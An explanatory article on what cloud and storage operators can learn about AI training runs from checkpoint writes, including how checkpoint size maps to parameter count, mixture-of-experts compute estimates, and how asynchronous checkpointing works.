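# What checkpoint writes to storage reveal about AI training runs

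## What is a checkpoint, and who sees it being written?

A checkpoint is a saved copy of everything a training run needs to resume from a given step. Developers of large AI models write checkpoints at regular intervals throughout a run, sometimes every few minutes and sometimes every couple of hours. For the largest models, each checkpoint is several terabytes. The data usually ends up on storage shared by all the machines in the cluster. It arrives in bursts, and the storage operator can measure their size and timing without opening a file. The operator may therefore have evidence that a customer is training a large model, and some evidence of the model's size.

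Interest in such evidence comes largely from proposals to regulate AI through the companies that rent out computing hardware. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued that these companies could recognize large training runs and report them to a government without inspecting any customer's code or data. They pointed to measurements that providers mostly already collect for billing and maintenance: how many GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic of AI) a customer has rented and for how long, how much power the machines draw, and how much traffic passes between them. Their long list of observable signs does not include writes to storage. Some of the listed signs can be hard to measure. When a customer rents a machine and installs all the software on it, the provider cannot easily read the usage counters on the chips. A storage service, however, has to handle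 every write to do its job.

### What a run has to save

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts. *Teaching The Old Dog New Tricks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes storage for training runs at the Chinese company ByteDance, defines a training step as processing one full batch of data and then updating the parameters once. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions about the batch. In the backward pass, the software calculates a gradient for every parameter, which is the direction and steepness of the change in error when that parameter changes. An algorithm called the optimizer then uses the gradients to update the parameters.

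Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps a running average *m* of each parameter's past gradients and another, *v*, of their squares. It moves the parameter by an amount proportional to *m*/√*v*, so a parameter moves faster when its gradients keep pointing the same way than when they jump about. Many runs also do their arithmetic with rounded two-byte numbers and keep a more precise four-byte copy of each parameter. The averages and the precise copies together make up the optimizer state. A run that restarted from the rounded weights alone would have to rebuild the averages from scratch and would take a different course.

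The rest of a checkpoint is small. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a lecture from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, lists the step number, the position in the training data, the state of the random-number generator and the schedule that sets the size of the updates. A checkpoint can omit gradients because the next step computes new ones. Foreman measured 232 GB for a model with 20 billion parameters. At ByteDance, checkpoints from runs on roughly 4,000 to 20,000 GPUs were between 1 and 10 TB. All these are full checkpoints, which include the optimizer state. Developers also write weights-only exports, which are smaller and are enough for testing or deploying a model, but not for resuming its training exactly.

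### Many machines in lockstep

No single GPU can hold a large model together with its training state. *The Guts of Large Language Model Checkpointing* (Lockwood and Kartik, 2024) uses the example of GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters. Its weights take about 350 GB at two bytes each, and gradients and optimizer state bring the total to seven times that. The eight GPUs in each machine split the calculations of each layer, and sixteen machines each take a share of the layers, so one copy of the model occupies 128 GPUs. A cluster of 128 machines can therefore hold eight copies. Each copy works through its own part of the batch, then the copies average their gradients and apply the same update, so they are identical again after every step.

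That averaging means that one failed machine stalls the entire job. A copy that has lost a GPU cannot deliver its gradients, and the other copies cannot finish the step without them. *Take a Break* (Mazzie, 2026), a talk from the memory maker Micron, gives this as the first reason for checkpoints. If machines fail independently, the average time between failures of the job is that of a single machine divided by the number of machines. In Foreman's example, a machine fails about once a year, so a job on 16,000 machines fails about 44 times a day. Meta's training run for the largest Llama 3 model used far fewer machines, because its 16,000 GPUs were grouped about eight to a machine. It had 419 failures in 54 days, or one every three hours. The state of a run is held in working memory, which normally empties when the job dies, so the machines have to repeat everything since the last checkpoint.

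The copies of the model are identical, so a checkpoint needs to save only one. Lockwood (2025) made this point in *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* when explaining records from VAST Data, a company whose storage systems serve many AI clusters. However, many runs reduce memory use by dividing the optimizer state among the copies, so no copy has all of it. *FFTrainer* (2025), which describes a system for fast recovery from failures, gives the amount that each GPU must then contribute. With φ parameters on the GPU and *d* copies of the model, the portion that no other GPU holds is 12φ/*d* bytes under Adam. The 12 bytes per parameter are four for the precise weight and four for each of the two averages. Together, the *d* GPUs that share those parameters contribute 12φ bytes, so doubling the number of copies halves each GPU's portion but leaves the total unchanged.

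So the size of a checkpoint depends on the size of the model and not on the size of the cluster, which is the main reason an outsider can hope to learn anything from it. Reads also depend on the number of machines, because parameters that the software saves once have to get back to every machine that uses them. Chen and colleagues found that in one of ByteDance's text runs, each machine wrote about 11 GB on average per save but read 688 GB on a restart.

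### Where the copies go

Training machines can hold a copy of the training state in three places: GPU memory, the main memory of the host (the computer that contains the GPUs), and the host's solid-state disks. The state is already in GPU memory, and a second copy of the model on other GPUs serves as a kind of backup. The host's memory and disks can each take a copy within seconds. Engineers call each machine a node, and its main memory and disks node-local storage.

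Shared storage is a separate system that every machine reaches over the network. It may be a file system, with directories and file names as on a personal computer. Lustre is a file system common at supercomputing centers, and Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), also rents it out as a managed service. According to AWS's *How to use Amazon FSx for Lustre CloudWatch metrics*, Lustre keeps data on one set of servers and names, directories and access permissions on another. Shared storage may instead be an object store, which keeps whole named objects in containers called buckets and accepts them through web requests.

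Faster places to save a checkpoint are also less safe. Mazzie gives one to two seconds for a save to local disk, but that copy can be lost with the machine, so most designs then copy the checkpoint elsewhere. Microsoft's Nebula software, according to Lockwood's notes, writes to main memory, then copies to the disk of an adjacent machine, then to an object store. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps small records of changes in local and neighboring memory and sends the larger complete copies to remote storage in the background. This background copying from node-local to shared storage is called the drain. It is generally the only stage a storage operator sees; Lockwood's *A Demand-Side Approach to Modeling Data Path Requirements for Training* lists the absence of node-local storage as a limitation of VAST's own data.

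Developers copy checkpoints off the training machines to guard against failures, and often also to test a model elsewhere while it is still training. Over 30 days at ByteDance, 19 training tasks went through 3,589 such tests, each loading a recent checkpoint on a separate cluster, in many cases in a different data center.

### Who runs the storage

In the first of three common arrangements, the cloud provider runs everything behind the network connection. CoreWeave, an AI-focused cloud company, builds and operates an object store of this kind, and its customers send data to it. The company that supplied the storage system may also be able to see checkpoints being written. Lockwood worked with telemetry, the routine operating records of storage systems, from 22 clusters at four cloud providers.

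A customer can also rent bare machines, with none of the provider's software on them, and turn some of them into storage servers. The provider then has no storage logs, but it still controls the network, as Heim and colleagues note. It could count the bytes flowing to the customer's storage servers if it knew which machines those were, though gradients and other heavy traffic between the same machines would make the count harder.

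Developers with their own data centers have the best records of checkpoint writes, but few outsiders can see them. ByteDance keeps its checkpoints on HDFS, an open-source file system, and DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, uses a system called 3FS. ByteDance's engineers collected the path, type, size and timing of each operation and matched these against timings from the training software to identify exactly which writes were checkpoints. A cloud provider has no comparable records, but it is a separate company from the developer. Heim and colleagues think that when the developer is its own provider, any check that depends on an independent provider is weaker.

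| What there is to observe | Provider of managed storage | Provider of bare machines | Developer in its own data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes written over time | Yes | Only as network traffic | Yes |
| Growth in stored data | Yes | No | Yes |
| Number and size of files or objects | Yes | No | Yes |
| Network addresses of the writing machines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| File or object names | Yes, where it logs requests | No | Yes |
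| Copies in memory or on local disks | No | No | Yes |
| Contents | Not if the customer encrypts before upload | No | Yes |

### What the records contain

The providers' manuals show how detailed storage monitoring can be. AWS's *Metrics and dimensions* lists metrics for S3, its object store, including bytes uploaded, the number of requests to store or delete objects, and the total size and number of objects in a bucket. The upload and request figures are available at one-minute intervals and the storage totals once a day, according to AWS's *Monitoring metrics with Amazon CloudWatch*. Access logs can record individual requests. The fields in AWS's *Log format in CloudWatch Logs* include the time, the requester and its network address, the operation, the object's name and size, and the duration in milliseconds. For managed Lustre, AWS's *Amazon FSx for Lustre metrics and dimensions* lists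 bytes written, files created and deleted, connected clients, and free space, all reported every minute. The dashboard described in CoreWeave's *CAIOS Usage* charts bandwidth, request rate and stored bytes per bucket. The logs described in Oracle's *Details for Object Storage* include the bucket, request type and client address.

These manuals describe what customers can see, and a documented log format does not prove that the provider holds logs for every customer. CoreWeave's per-request logs are still in limited availability. A customer has to request them and grant permission, and CoreWeave then delivers them to a bucket in the customer's own organization. AWS delivers S3 metrics on a best-effort basis, as Oracle does with its logs, so a few entries may be late or missing. Those gaps would matter in a billing dispute but would hardly affect a search for a burst of several terabytes.

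Billing sets a firmer minimum for what a provider can see. CoreWeave measures each customer's stored data at least once an hour and charges for the hourly average. In many runs, hourly averages are too coarse to show individual checkpoints. One run that Lockwood examined, for a model of about 800 billion parameters, drained a checkpoint to storage every 40 minutes, taking about 3.6 minutes each time. Hourly averages would show only a gradual rise in stored data, or little change if the customer deleted old checkpoints as new ones came in. A count of bytes written per minute would show each checkpoint.

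### What encryption hides

Encrypting a checkpoint protects its contents but leaves most of these records unchanged. By default, CoreWeave encrypts all object data on its disks but not the names of buckets and objects or the tags that customers attach to them. It warns customers to keep confidential information out of those fields, but training software tends to use informative names. A directory called "checkpoint-729", an example from Foreman's lecture, reveals that it holds a checkpoint and probably how far the run has got. Customers can easily replace such names with random strings.

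Customers can supply their own encryption keys, though at CoreWeave the provider's software still encrypts and decrypts the data. A customer who wants to rule out access altogether can encrypt the data on the training machines before sending it, so that the provider can't read what it stores. But encryption adds at most a few bytes per block or file, so 5 TB of optimizer state and weights is still about 5 TB. The encrypted data also leaves the same machines at the same time and takes about as long to arrive.

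Network encryption hides object names and request types from anyone watching the cables, such as the provider of bare machines, but that observer can still see the sender, receiver, volume and time. The storage service must decrypt the request to carry it out, so it still learns the object's name and size.

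## How closely does a checkpoint's size give the size of the model?

Encryption hides a checkpoint's contents but not its size, and dividing the size by the number of bytes saved per parameter gives the model's parameter count. An operator who knows the bytes per parameter can get an almost exact count. Usually the operator has to guess, because the figure depends on the optimizer, the number formats and what the developer chooses to save. For runs that use Adam, engineers variously assume 12, 14 or 16 bytes, and choosing the wrong one of these changes the estimate by between an eighth and a third. Other setups can change it by a factor of two or more.

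### Where 12, 14 and 16 bytes come from

Runs that keep both rounded and precise weights usually store the rounded ones in BF16, which takes two bytes per number, and the precise ones in FP32, which takes four. GPUs multiply BF16 numbers much faster, but a single update is often hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the weight it changes, so adding it to a BF16 weight may change nothing once the result is rounded. The optimizer therefore updates the FP32 copy, and the software rounds that copy to BF16 for the next step.

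The 12 bytes hold the FP32 weight and Adam's two running averages, the first moment *m* and the second moment *v*, at four bytes each.

The BF16 weights are optional because the software can recreate them by rounding the FP32 weights again. A developer may save them anyway, which brings the total to 14 bytes per parameter. Lockwood uses this figure to calculate how much storage bandwidth a training cluster needs.

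The 16-byte rule began as an estimate of GPU memory. Lockwood's online notes, *LLM training*, trace it to a 2020 paper on ZeRO, a method of dividing the training state among GPUs. That paper put the memory needed for a trillion-parameter model at about 16 terabytes, or 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for the gradient, and 12 for the FP32 copy of the weight and the two moments. A checkpoint can omit the gradients, so 16 bytes per parameter is too high for a checkpoint that contains only what the run needs to resume.

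Other memory figures are even less useful as divisors. The same notes mention a 2023 paper on training with the Frontier supercomputer that gives 24 bytes per parameter, although the items it lists add up to 14 bytes. Microsoft's statement that a 40 GB GPU can hold a model of 1.2 billion parameters implies about 32 bytes per parameter, probably because the 40 GB includes working memory that does not grow in proportion to the model.

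| What the checkpoint holds | Bytes per parameter | Size for 500 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 weights and both Adam moments | 12 | 6.0 TB |
| The same, plus BF16 weights | 14 | 7.0 TB |
| The same, plus BF16 weights and gradients | 16 | 8.0 TB |
| FP32 weights and one FP32 momentum (the Muon optimizer) | 8 | 4.0 TB |
| FP32 weights and two 8-bit moments | 6 | 3.0 TB |
| FP32 weights and two 4-bit moments | 5 | 2.5 TB |
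| BF16 weights only (an export) | 2 | 1.0 TB |

Checkpoints with different contents can also take up the same number of bytes per parameter. An NVIDIA article for developers breaks down the checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model into BF16 weights, two FP32 moments and BF16 gradients. That is 2 + 8 + 2, or 12 bytes again, but this checkpoint includes gradients and has no FP32 weights. An operator who measures only the total cannot tell it from the usual 12-byte kind, but the difference does not affect the estimate of the model's size.

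Mistaking binary units for decimal ones makes the estimate too low. NVIDIA gives the total as 782 GB and explains that it is counting in binary gigabytes of 2³⁰ bytes, or about 1.07 billion. In decimal gigabytes, the checkpoint is 840 GB. Someone who read the 782 as decimal gigabytes and divided by 12 bytes per parameter would get 65 billion parameters, 7% too few. For terabytes, the two conventions differ by 10%, more than half the difference between the 12-byte and 14-byte rules.

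### A direct check

*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the Allen Institute for AI's training software, gives both a model's parameter count and the size of its checkpoint, so we can test this arithmetic. The model had 166.72 billion parameters. At 12 bytes per parameter, its checkpoint should have taken 1,863.29 GiB (binary gigabytes). The files saved at step 10,000 took 1,863.33 GiB, or about 2.0 TB in decimal units.

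The difference is 0.04 GiB, around 0.002% of the total, and it accounts for everything else in the checkpoint, including the index of the saved pieces. An operator who read the file sizes and knew that the software saved 12 bytes per parameter would have calculated 166.73 billion parameters. The same file sizes would give 143 billion under the 14-byte rule and 125 billion under the 16-byte rule.

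This is a single checkpoint from a single run, but a match to five digits is unlikely to be luck. Foreman's figure of 232 GB for a 20-billion-parameter model works out at 11.6 bytes per parameter, though this is a looser check because the parameter count is a round number. Both results support the accounting, but an outsider can't use them to tell which version of it a particular customer's software follows.

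Switching to faster eight-bit arithmetic doesn't necessarily make a checkpoint smaller. The software used for the Olmo run can do many of its multiplications in MXFP8, an eight-bit format in which small blocks of numbers share a scale factor. It derives the eight-bit weights from the FP32 weights, as it does the BF16 weights, and rebuilds both after loading a checkpoint, so the checkpoint still takes up 12 bytes per parameter.

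The number of GPUs does not affect the calculation either, since a checkpoint needs only one copy of the model. Tao and colleagues' software labels each saved piece with its position in the complete array of weights or moments. If the developer moves the run to a different number of GPUs, the number and size of the pieces change, and those of the files may too, but the pieces together still cover the same arrays exactly once.

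### Optimizers that keep less

Adam's two moments account for eight of the 12 bytes, so changing the optimizer can greatly change the size of the checkpoint. The most important alternative is Muon. For each large weight matrix inside the model, Muon keeps a single running average of past gradients, called the momentum. It then adjusts the whole matrix of proposed changes so that the update has about the same strength in every direction. This adjustment replaces *v*, Adam's record of how large each parameter's gradients have been.

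Without Adam's second moment, the FP32 weight and momentum take eight bytes per parameter, or 10 with a BF16 copy. *Muon-RT* (Das, Verma and Mishra, 2026) notes that developers typically still use AdamW, a common variant of Adam that stores both moments, for the tables that convert text to and from numbers and for some small vectors. These parts are a small share of the parameters in a very large model, so the average stays close to eight bytes.

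Das and colleagues list the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 among those trained with Muon or its variants. If an operator applied the rule of 14 bytes per parameter to a trillion-parameter model whose checkpoint stores eight bytes per parameter, the estimate would be 571 billion parameters, little more than half the true figure.

A developer can also add to the state. Das and colleagues study self-distillation, in which a model learns from a "teacher" that is a slowly moving average of its own past weights. The run must also keep the teacher, which adds an array as large as the model. If all the arrays are in FP32, Muon with a teacher needs 12 bytes per parameter and AdamW with a teacher needs 16. An operator who measured 12 bytes per parameter therefore couldn't tell from that figure whether the run used plain Adam or Muon with a teacher. In their tests on a model with about seven billion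 parameters, the persistent state took 129.0 GB of GPU memory with AdamW and 103.2 GB with Muon. It took 75.4 GB with their own method, which computes updates from the difference between teacher and student instead of a separate momentum. A checkpoint of the same arrays would shrink in much the same way.

Developers can also store the moments in fewer bits. Researchers published an eight-bit version in 2021 and a four-bit version of AdamW in 2023. Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *BReD* why this is harder than rounding a finished model once. At every step the software reads the stored average, updates it, rounds it and writes it back, so each rounding error becomes part of the next average. If each step keeps a share β of the old average, an existing error *e* becomes β*e* plus a new rounding error. A rounding method that errs by *b* in the same direction every time builds up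 a lasting error of *b*/(1 − β), which is a thousand times *b* when β is 0.999.

Their remedy is to add a pseudorandom offset before rounding and subtract the same offset when reading the number back, so the errors cancel on average. The software regenerates the offsets from a seed, so it does not have to store them. With four-bit moments, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) stayed within 0.5 of the full-precision result in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Average scores on standard tests stayed within 0.7 points.

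At four bits, the two moments together take one byte per parameter, plus a small shared scale factor, and the checkpoint falls to about five bytes per parameter. The 14-byte rule would then give 36% of the model's true size. However, the largest model Zhan and colleagues pretrained had 3.4 billion parameters, and the developers of Olmo and of the much larger model in the next example kept their optimizer state in FP32. For now, an operator has more reason to worry about Muon than about four-bit moments.

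The size of some checkpoints doesn't indicate the model's parameter count. Software may compress checkpoints or write only what has changed since the last one, and a run that trains only a small add-on to a finished model may save just the add-on.

### Working backwards from Beam

A fairer test of the method is to estimate a model's size from its checkpoint size alone, then compare the estimate with the actual size. Reflection, an American AI company, has published the figures needed to do this for Beam, its first open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) states that the model has 501.3 billion parameters and that a full checkpoint was 7.7 TB during pretraining and 14.5 TB during the later stage of reinforcement learning. In that stage, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns high scores.

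| Divisor | Estimate from 7.7 TB (pretraining) | Error | Estimate from 14.5 TB (reinforcement learning) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 bytes | 642 billion | +28% | 1.21 trillion | +141% |
| 14 bytes | 550 billion | +10% | 1.04 trillion | +107% |
| 16 bytes | 481 billion | −4% | 906 billion | +81% |

For pretraining, the operator could use any of the three rules to work out that the customer's model has roughly half a trillion parameters. The true divisor was about 15.4 bytes per parameter, which is hard to explain. Reflection's engineers kept FP32 copies of the parameters and FP32 optimizer state, and they used AdamC, a variant of Adam. That should take 12 bytes per parameter, or 14 with BF16 weights. At 14 bytes, the checkpoint would have been 7.0 TB, which is 0.7 TB too small. Adding complete BF16 gradients would make it 8.0 TB, which is too large. Reading "TB" as binary units raises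 the divisor to 16.9 bytes, which fits no better. The 16-byte rule comes closest here, but that is not evidence that Beam's checkpoints contained what the rule assumes.

The reinforcement-learning checkpoint is a more serious problem because it takes up 28.9 bytes per parameter, so under the 14-byte rule a model of half a trillion parameters looks like one of a trillion. In its accounts of checkpointing and the reinforcement-learning system, Reflection doesn't explain why the figure nearly doubles. It lists the contents of these checkpoints as the model, the optimizer, the training counters and the state of the data pipeline.

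A spare copy of the weights would add only 1.0 TB in BF16 or 2.0 TB in FP32, too little to explain the extra 6.8 TB. A second complete training state, at 14 bytes per parameter, would add 7.0 TB, which is close, but Reflection does not mention one. The extra data could also come from the data pipeline. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples, and Reflection's software recorded information about each generated token (a word or piece of a word), including which version of the model produced it and which parts of the model processed it. How much of this information went into the checkpoints is unknown.

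An operator would therefore need to know the stage of training before choosing a divisor. The checkpoint schedule might indicate the stage, since Reflection saved every 250 steps in pretraining and every two steps in reinforcement learning. The customer's history would also help, because an operator who had seen the same customer write 7.7 TB checkpoints for three weeks would have reason to doubt that the model had doubled in size.

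Weights-only exports can also narrow the range, because they leave out the optimizer state, which is the hardest part to guess. A BF16 export of Beam would be 1.0 TB, and dividing by two bytes per parameter gives 501 billion parameters. But exports vary in precision, and Reflection also released Beam in an eight-bit version, at about one byte per parameter. An operator who saw a 1.0 TB export beside a 7.7 TB checkpoint could explain the pair as a 500-billion-parameter model trained with something like Adam and exported in BF16, or as a trillion-parameter model trained with Muon and exported in eight bits, which would have a checkpoint of about 8 TB. The export rules out many possibilities but leaves these two model sizes, which differ by a factor of two.

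Without knowing the customer's software, an observer can estimate a model's size only within a broad range, even from a plain pretraining checkpoint. A 7.7 TB checkpoint would hold 481 billion parameters at 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.5 trillion at five bytes. That range is narrow enough to distinguish a large model from a small one, but too wide for a rule that depends on an exact size.

### Why VAST's model sizes are not a test

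Lockwood's surveys of VAST's customers give model sizes for hundreds of runs, but these sizes can't be used to test the 14-byte rule because he calculated them with it. His 2025 survey of 40 large runs reports models from 45 billion to over one trillion parameters. VAST did not get those sizes from the developers. Lockwood explains in a footnote that he grouped the checkpoints that seemed to belong to the same run, took a typical size for each group, and assumed 14 bytes per parameter.

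He puts the resulting uncertainty at about 15% either way, which is close to the error that choosing between the common rules would produce. The 14-byte estimate is 14% too low for a run that saved 12 bytes per parameter and 14% too high for one that saved 16. The margin does not cover a run that used Muon and saved eight bytes per parameter, for which the estimate would be 43% too low, or a run that saved as much as Beam did in reinforcement learning.

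The same caution applies to Lockwood's later survey of 931 training jobs, with models from 36 billion to 1.3 trillion parameters. His slides again give checkpoint size as around 14 bytes per parameter. If he used that figure to calculate the model sizes, as in the earlier survey, multiplying them by 14 gives the checkpoint sizes that VAST's systems measured, which range from about 0.5 TB to 18 TB. The largest checkpoint could belong to a model of 1.1 trillion parameters at 16 bytes each, or of 2.3 trillion at eight. Lockwood was working out how much bandwidth storage needs, which depends much more on the checkpoint size than on the parameter count. Evidence that checkpoint size can be used to infer model size has to come from elsewhere, such as Olmo and Beam, where the developer has published both numbers, but there are far fewer such cases.

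### Total parameters and active parameters

Even an exact parameter count may be a poor guide to how much computation went into a model, because many of the largest models are now mixtures of experts. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token passes through all the parameters of each layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain separate small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The parameters that process a given token are called the active parameters.

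Tao and colleagues write the relation as two sums. If a model has *N* experts and uses *K* of them for each token, then

total parameters = *A* + *N* × *E*

active parameters = *A* + *K* × *E*

where *A* is the number of parameters that every token uses and *E* is the number in one expert. Beam has 256 experts per layer and uses eight, with 501.3 billion parameters in total and 23.4 billion active. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that 248 experts contain 477.9 billion parameters, so *E* is about 1.9 billion (counting one expert from each of the 49 layers that have them) and *A* is about 8 billion. Each token uses 3% of the experts and just under 5% of the model.

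A checkpoint of a mixture-of-experts model includes all the experts. Each expert has its own weights and optimizer moments, and because different tokens go to different experts, the router may use all of them over a batch. The checkpoint's size therefore depends on the total number of parameters, while the amount of computation depends on the number of active parameters.

The usual estimate of training compute is 6*ND* arithmetic operations, where *N* now stands for the number of parameters and *D* for the number of training tokens. For each token, the forward pass needs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and the backward pass costs about twice as much. For a mixture of experts, *N* has to be the number of active parameters, and Reflection's engineers count it this way. They pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens:

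6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

An outsider who worked out the total from the checkpoint and assumed a dense model would get

6 × 501.3 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations

The second figure is 21 times the first. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties. Beam's pretraining is well below that threshold by the correct count but far above it by the mistaken one.

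No standard ratio of total to active parameters would correct the error, because the ratio varies too much between models. Among the models that Reflection compares with Beam, it ranges from 10 for Nemotron 3 Ultra to 47 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash have 744 billion and 748 billion total parameters, so their checkpoints would differ in size by about half a percent if their developers saved the same state for each parameter. But GLM 5.2 has 40 billion active parameters and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 16 billion, so GLM 5.2 would need two and a half times as much computation to train on the same amount of text. A checkpoint's size also doesn't indicate how much text the model was trained on, because it stays the same from the first step to the last.

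A provider that also rents out the GPUs can estimate compute better, because it knows how many chips the customer used and for how long. Beam's pretraining took 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs, each capable of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ BF16 operations per second. They could have performed 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations if they had run at full speed without a pause. Training a dense model of the size the checkpoint suggests would have required nearly three times that, so the provider could rule out a dense model if it also knew roughly how much text the customer was training on.

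It is harder to tell from outside whether the run crossed the threshold. To reach 10²⁵ operations in that time, the chips would have needed to average 38% of their top speed. That is possible in general, since *LLM training* assumes 40% in a sample calculation for an earlier generation of GPU. Reflection reports that its chips averaged 18% and that 77% of the time was spent on steps it kept. Those figures give about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is within 10% of the estimate from active parameters. However, they come from Reflection's own training software, which a storage operator cannot see.

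## How does a checkpoint get from the GPUs to shared storage?

A checkpoint starts out spread across the memory of hundreds or thousands of GPUs. The training software copies the data into each host's main memory, arranges it into files and sends the files over the network to shared storage in parallel. The method affects how fast the data arrives and whether the GPUs have to stop in the meantime, but hardly changes the number of bytes that arrive.

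### Stopping the run to save it

All parts of a checkpoint have to come from the same training step. The optimizer changes the parameters and moments at the end of every step, so copying them while training continues could mix arrays from before and after an update. A run that resumed from this mixture would start from a state the model had never been in. The simplest way to prevent this is a synchronous save, which pauses training until the save is complete.

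*DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) timed the stages of such a save on one GPU of a run training a seven-billion-parameter model. The run used the standard save function in DeepSpeed, Microsoft's open-source training software. Copying the GPU's share of the state to host memory took 1.9 seconds. Serialization, which turns a program's data structures into bytes that can be written to a file, took 3.9 seconds. Writing the files to a shared Lustre system took 16.1 seconds, so the whole save held up training for about 22 seconds.

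Most of the serialization was unnecessary because weights and moments are already stored in memory as contiguous blocks of bytes, which software can write out unchanged. Only small items, such as settings and random-number state, need converting. When Maurya and colleagues handled the two kinds of data separately, the time for this stage fell to 0.016 seconds.

Writing to storage took much longer than the other stages, and it does not require the GPUs. Once the state is in host memory, the GPUs can begin the next training step while the host's processors write the copy to storage. Engineers call this asynchronous checkpointing.

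### Saving in the background

In 2021 many developers still saved only at the end of each full pass through the training data, so saves could be hours apart. *CheckFreq* (Mohan, Phanishayee and Chidambaram, 2021) reduced the overhead of frequent saves by splitting each one into two phases. It first copies the training state into memory, which is called the snapshot, and then writes the snapshot to disk in the background. Training can also continue during the snapshot, because the next forward and backward passes read the weights without changing them. If the copy is unfinished when the optimizer is ready to update the weights, the update waits.

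In a test on VGG16, an image-recognition model, using a machine with a solid-state disk, a synchronous save stalled training for 3.6 seconds. Moving only the disk writes to the background cut the stall to 1.5 seconds, and overlapping the snapshot with training as well cut it to 0.3 seconds. The models tested were small by current standards, with checkpoints of 5 GB at most, and the software wrote to disks inside the training machine, so the experiments show little about thousands of machines writing to shared storage at once. Software for much larger models still follows the same two phases.

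Larger runs complicate checkpointing because each GPU holds many separate arrays. In Maurya and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter run, a single GPU had 106 arrays, ranging from 8 KB to 3.5 GB, which went into 20 files. Older asynchronous software copied and wrote such files one after another, so only the last write overlapped with training. DataStates-LLM instead reserves an area of host memory at the start, reuses it for every checkpoint and copies all the arrays into it during the forward and backward passes. It starts writing to storage as soon as the first pieces reach the host. These writes can continue while the optimizer updates the weights because they read from the copy in host memory.

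Training then has to wait only if the copy to the host is not ready in time for the update, a case Mohan and colleagues had already dealt with, or if the reserved memory is still full of an earlier checkpoint that has not reached storage. Saving too often for the storage system therefore slows down the run even with asynchronous software. Maurya and colleagues tested their system under this kind of load, saving after every step on up to 256 GPUs, and training finished 1.3 to 2.2 times as fast as with the alternatives. The gain is smaller for runs that save less often.

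The copy from GPU to host can take too long to fit into one step. *GoCkpt* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) spreads it over several steps. Because the pieces then come from different steps, the software also copies the gradients from those steps, and the host's processors use them to update the older pieces. This reduced the pauses by as much as 86.7% compared with methods that overlap the copy with a single step, and raised training speed by 4.8%. A storage operator would notice little difference, because writing to disk still begins only after the host has a complete, consistent copy.

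### Beam's separate service

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a separate service on each machine that handles serialization and file writing instead of the training program. Between training steps, a short preparation phase identifies what to save and starts copying it from the GPUs into host memory that the training program and the service share. As in CheckFreq, the optimizer then waits until the copies that read its arrays are complete. Reflection's engineers call this a mutation fence. It covers only the copy to host memory, so the optimizer never waits for the storage system.

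A separate service mainly helps when something breaks. If the storage system stops responding, the service may hang, but the training program can continue. If the training program crashes, the service can still finish writing a checkpoint that has already reached host memory. A storage operator could therefore see a complete checkpoint arrive after the GPUs have stopped work, which matters when dating a failure from storage records. The service can also export other training data, such as the intermediate values a model computes, so a large write from it is not necessarily a checkpoint.

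### What asynchronous saving gains

NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) gives figures from large production runs for a family of models that interpret and generate video, mainly for robotics and self-driving cars. Asynchronous saving cut total training time by 4% for the smaller model, Nano, and by 9% for the larger one, Super, compared with synchronous saves every 30 minutes. The average save took 72 seconds for Nano and 167 for Super, which is 4% and just over 9% of 30 minutes, so asynchronous saving removed nearly all the time that the GPUs would have spent waiting. It used a modest amount of extra host memory.

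Developers of other kinds of models have the same incentive. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports that with asynchronous saving, each save blocked training for 77% less time.

In practice, some pauses remain. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the Korean software company Lablup, describes 55 days of records from a cluster of 504 GPUs where the company helped run the training of Solar Open, a language model with 102 billion parameters. GPU activity normally stayed above 99% but dipped briefly at each save, exactly when writes to storage jumped. A provider that measured both could match the dips with the bursts of writes and be more confident that the writes were checkpoints. Better asynchronous saving makes the dips smaller and harder to detect, but the bursts remain.

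### What arrives at the storage system

Each GPU usually has its own process on the host, and each process writes its own share of the checkpoint. PyTorch, the most widely used software library for training AI models, produces at least one file per process, according to PyTorch's *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022). The processes first coordinate a plan for which process writes what, so they do not have to exchange the arrays themselves. If several GPUs hold the same array, NVIDIA's software for Cosmos 3 has the lowest-numbered process in the group write it, so that on a restart each process has to read only its own file and the one from that process. The software also makes the plan once and reuses it for later saves, which cut the overhead of saving by about 60%.

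Many machines write a checkpoint to shared storage at once, in a burst. In Lablup's records, 60 machines wrote about 1.3 TB per checkpoint, and in 88% of the bursts at least 50 of them were sending data at the same time. Forty-eight of the machines sent about 26 GB each, and the other 12 sent 2 GB each.

The number of files depends mostly on the software. DeepSpeed can produce hundreds or thousands of files per checkpoint, according to *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (Gossman, Maurya and colleagues, 2025). TorchSnapshot, another tool for PyTorch, cuts large arrays into 512 MB pieces by default and writes each to its own file. Storage systems handle a few large files better than many small ones, so Gossman and colleagues recommend combining the pieces before writing them. A developer who follows this advice will greatly reduce the number of files without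 changing the model.

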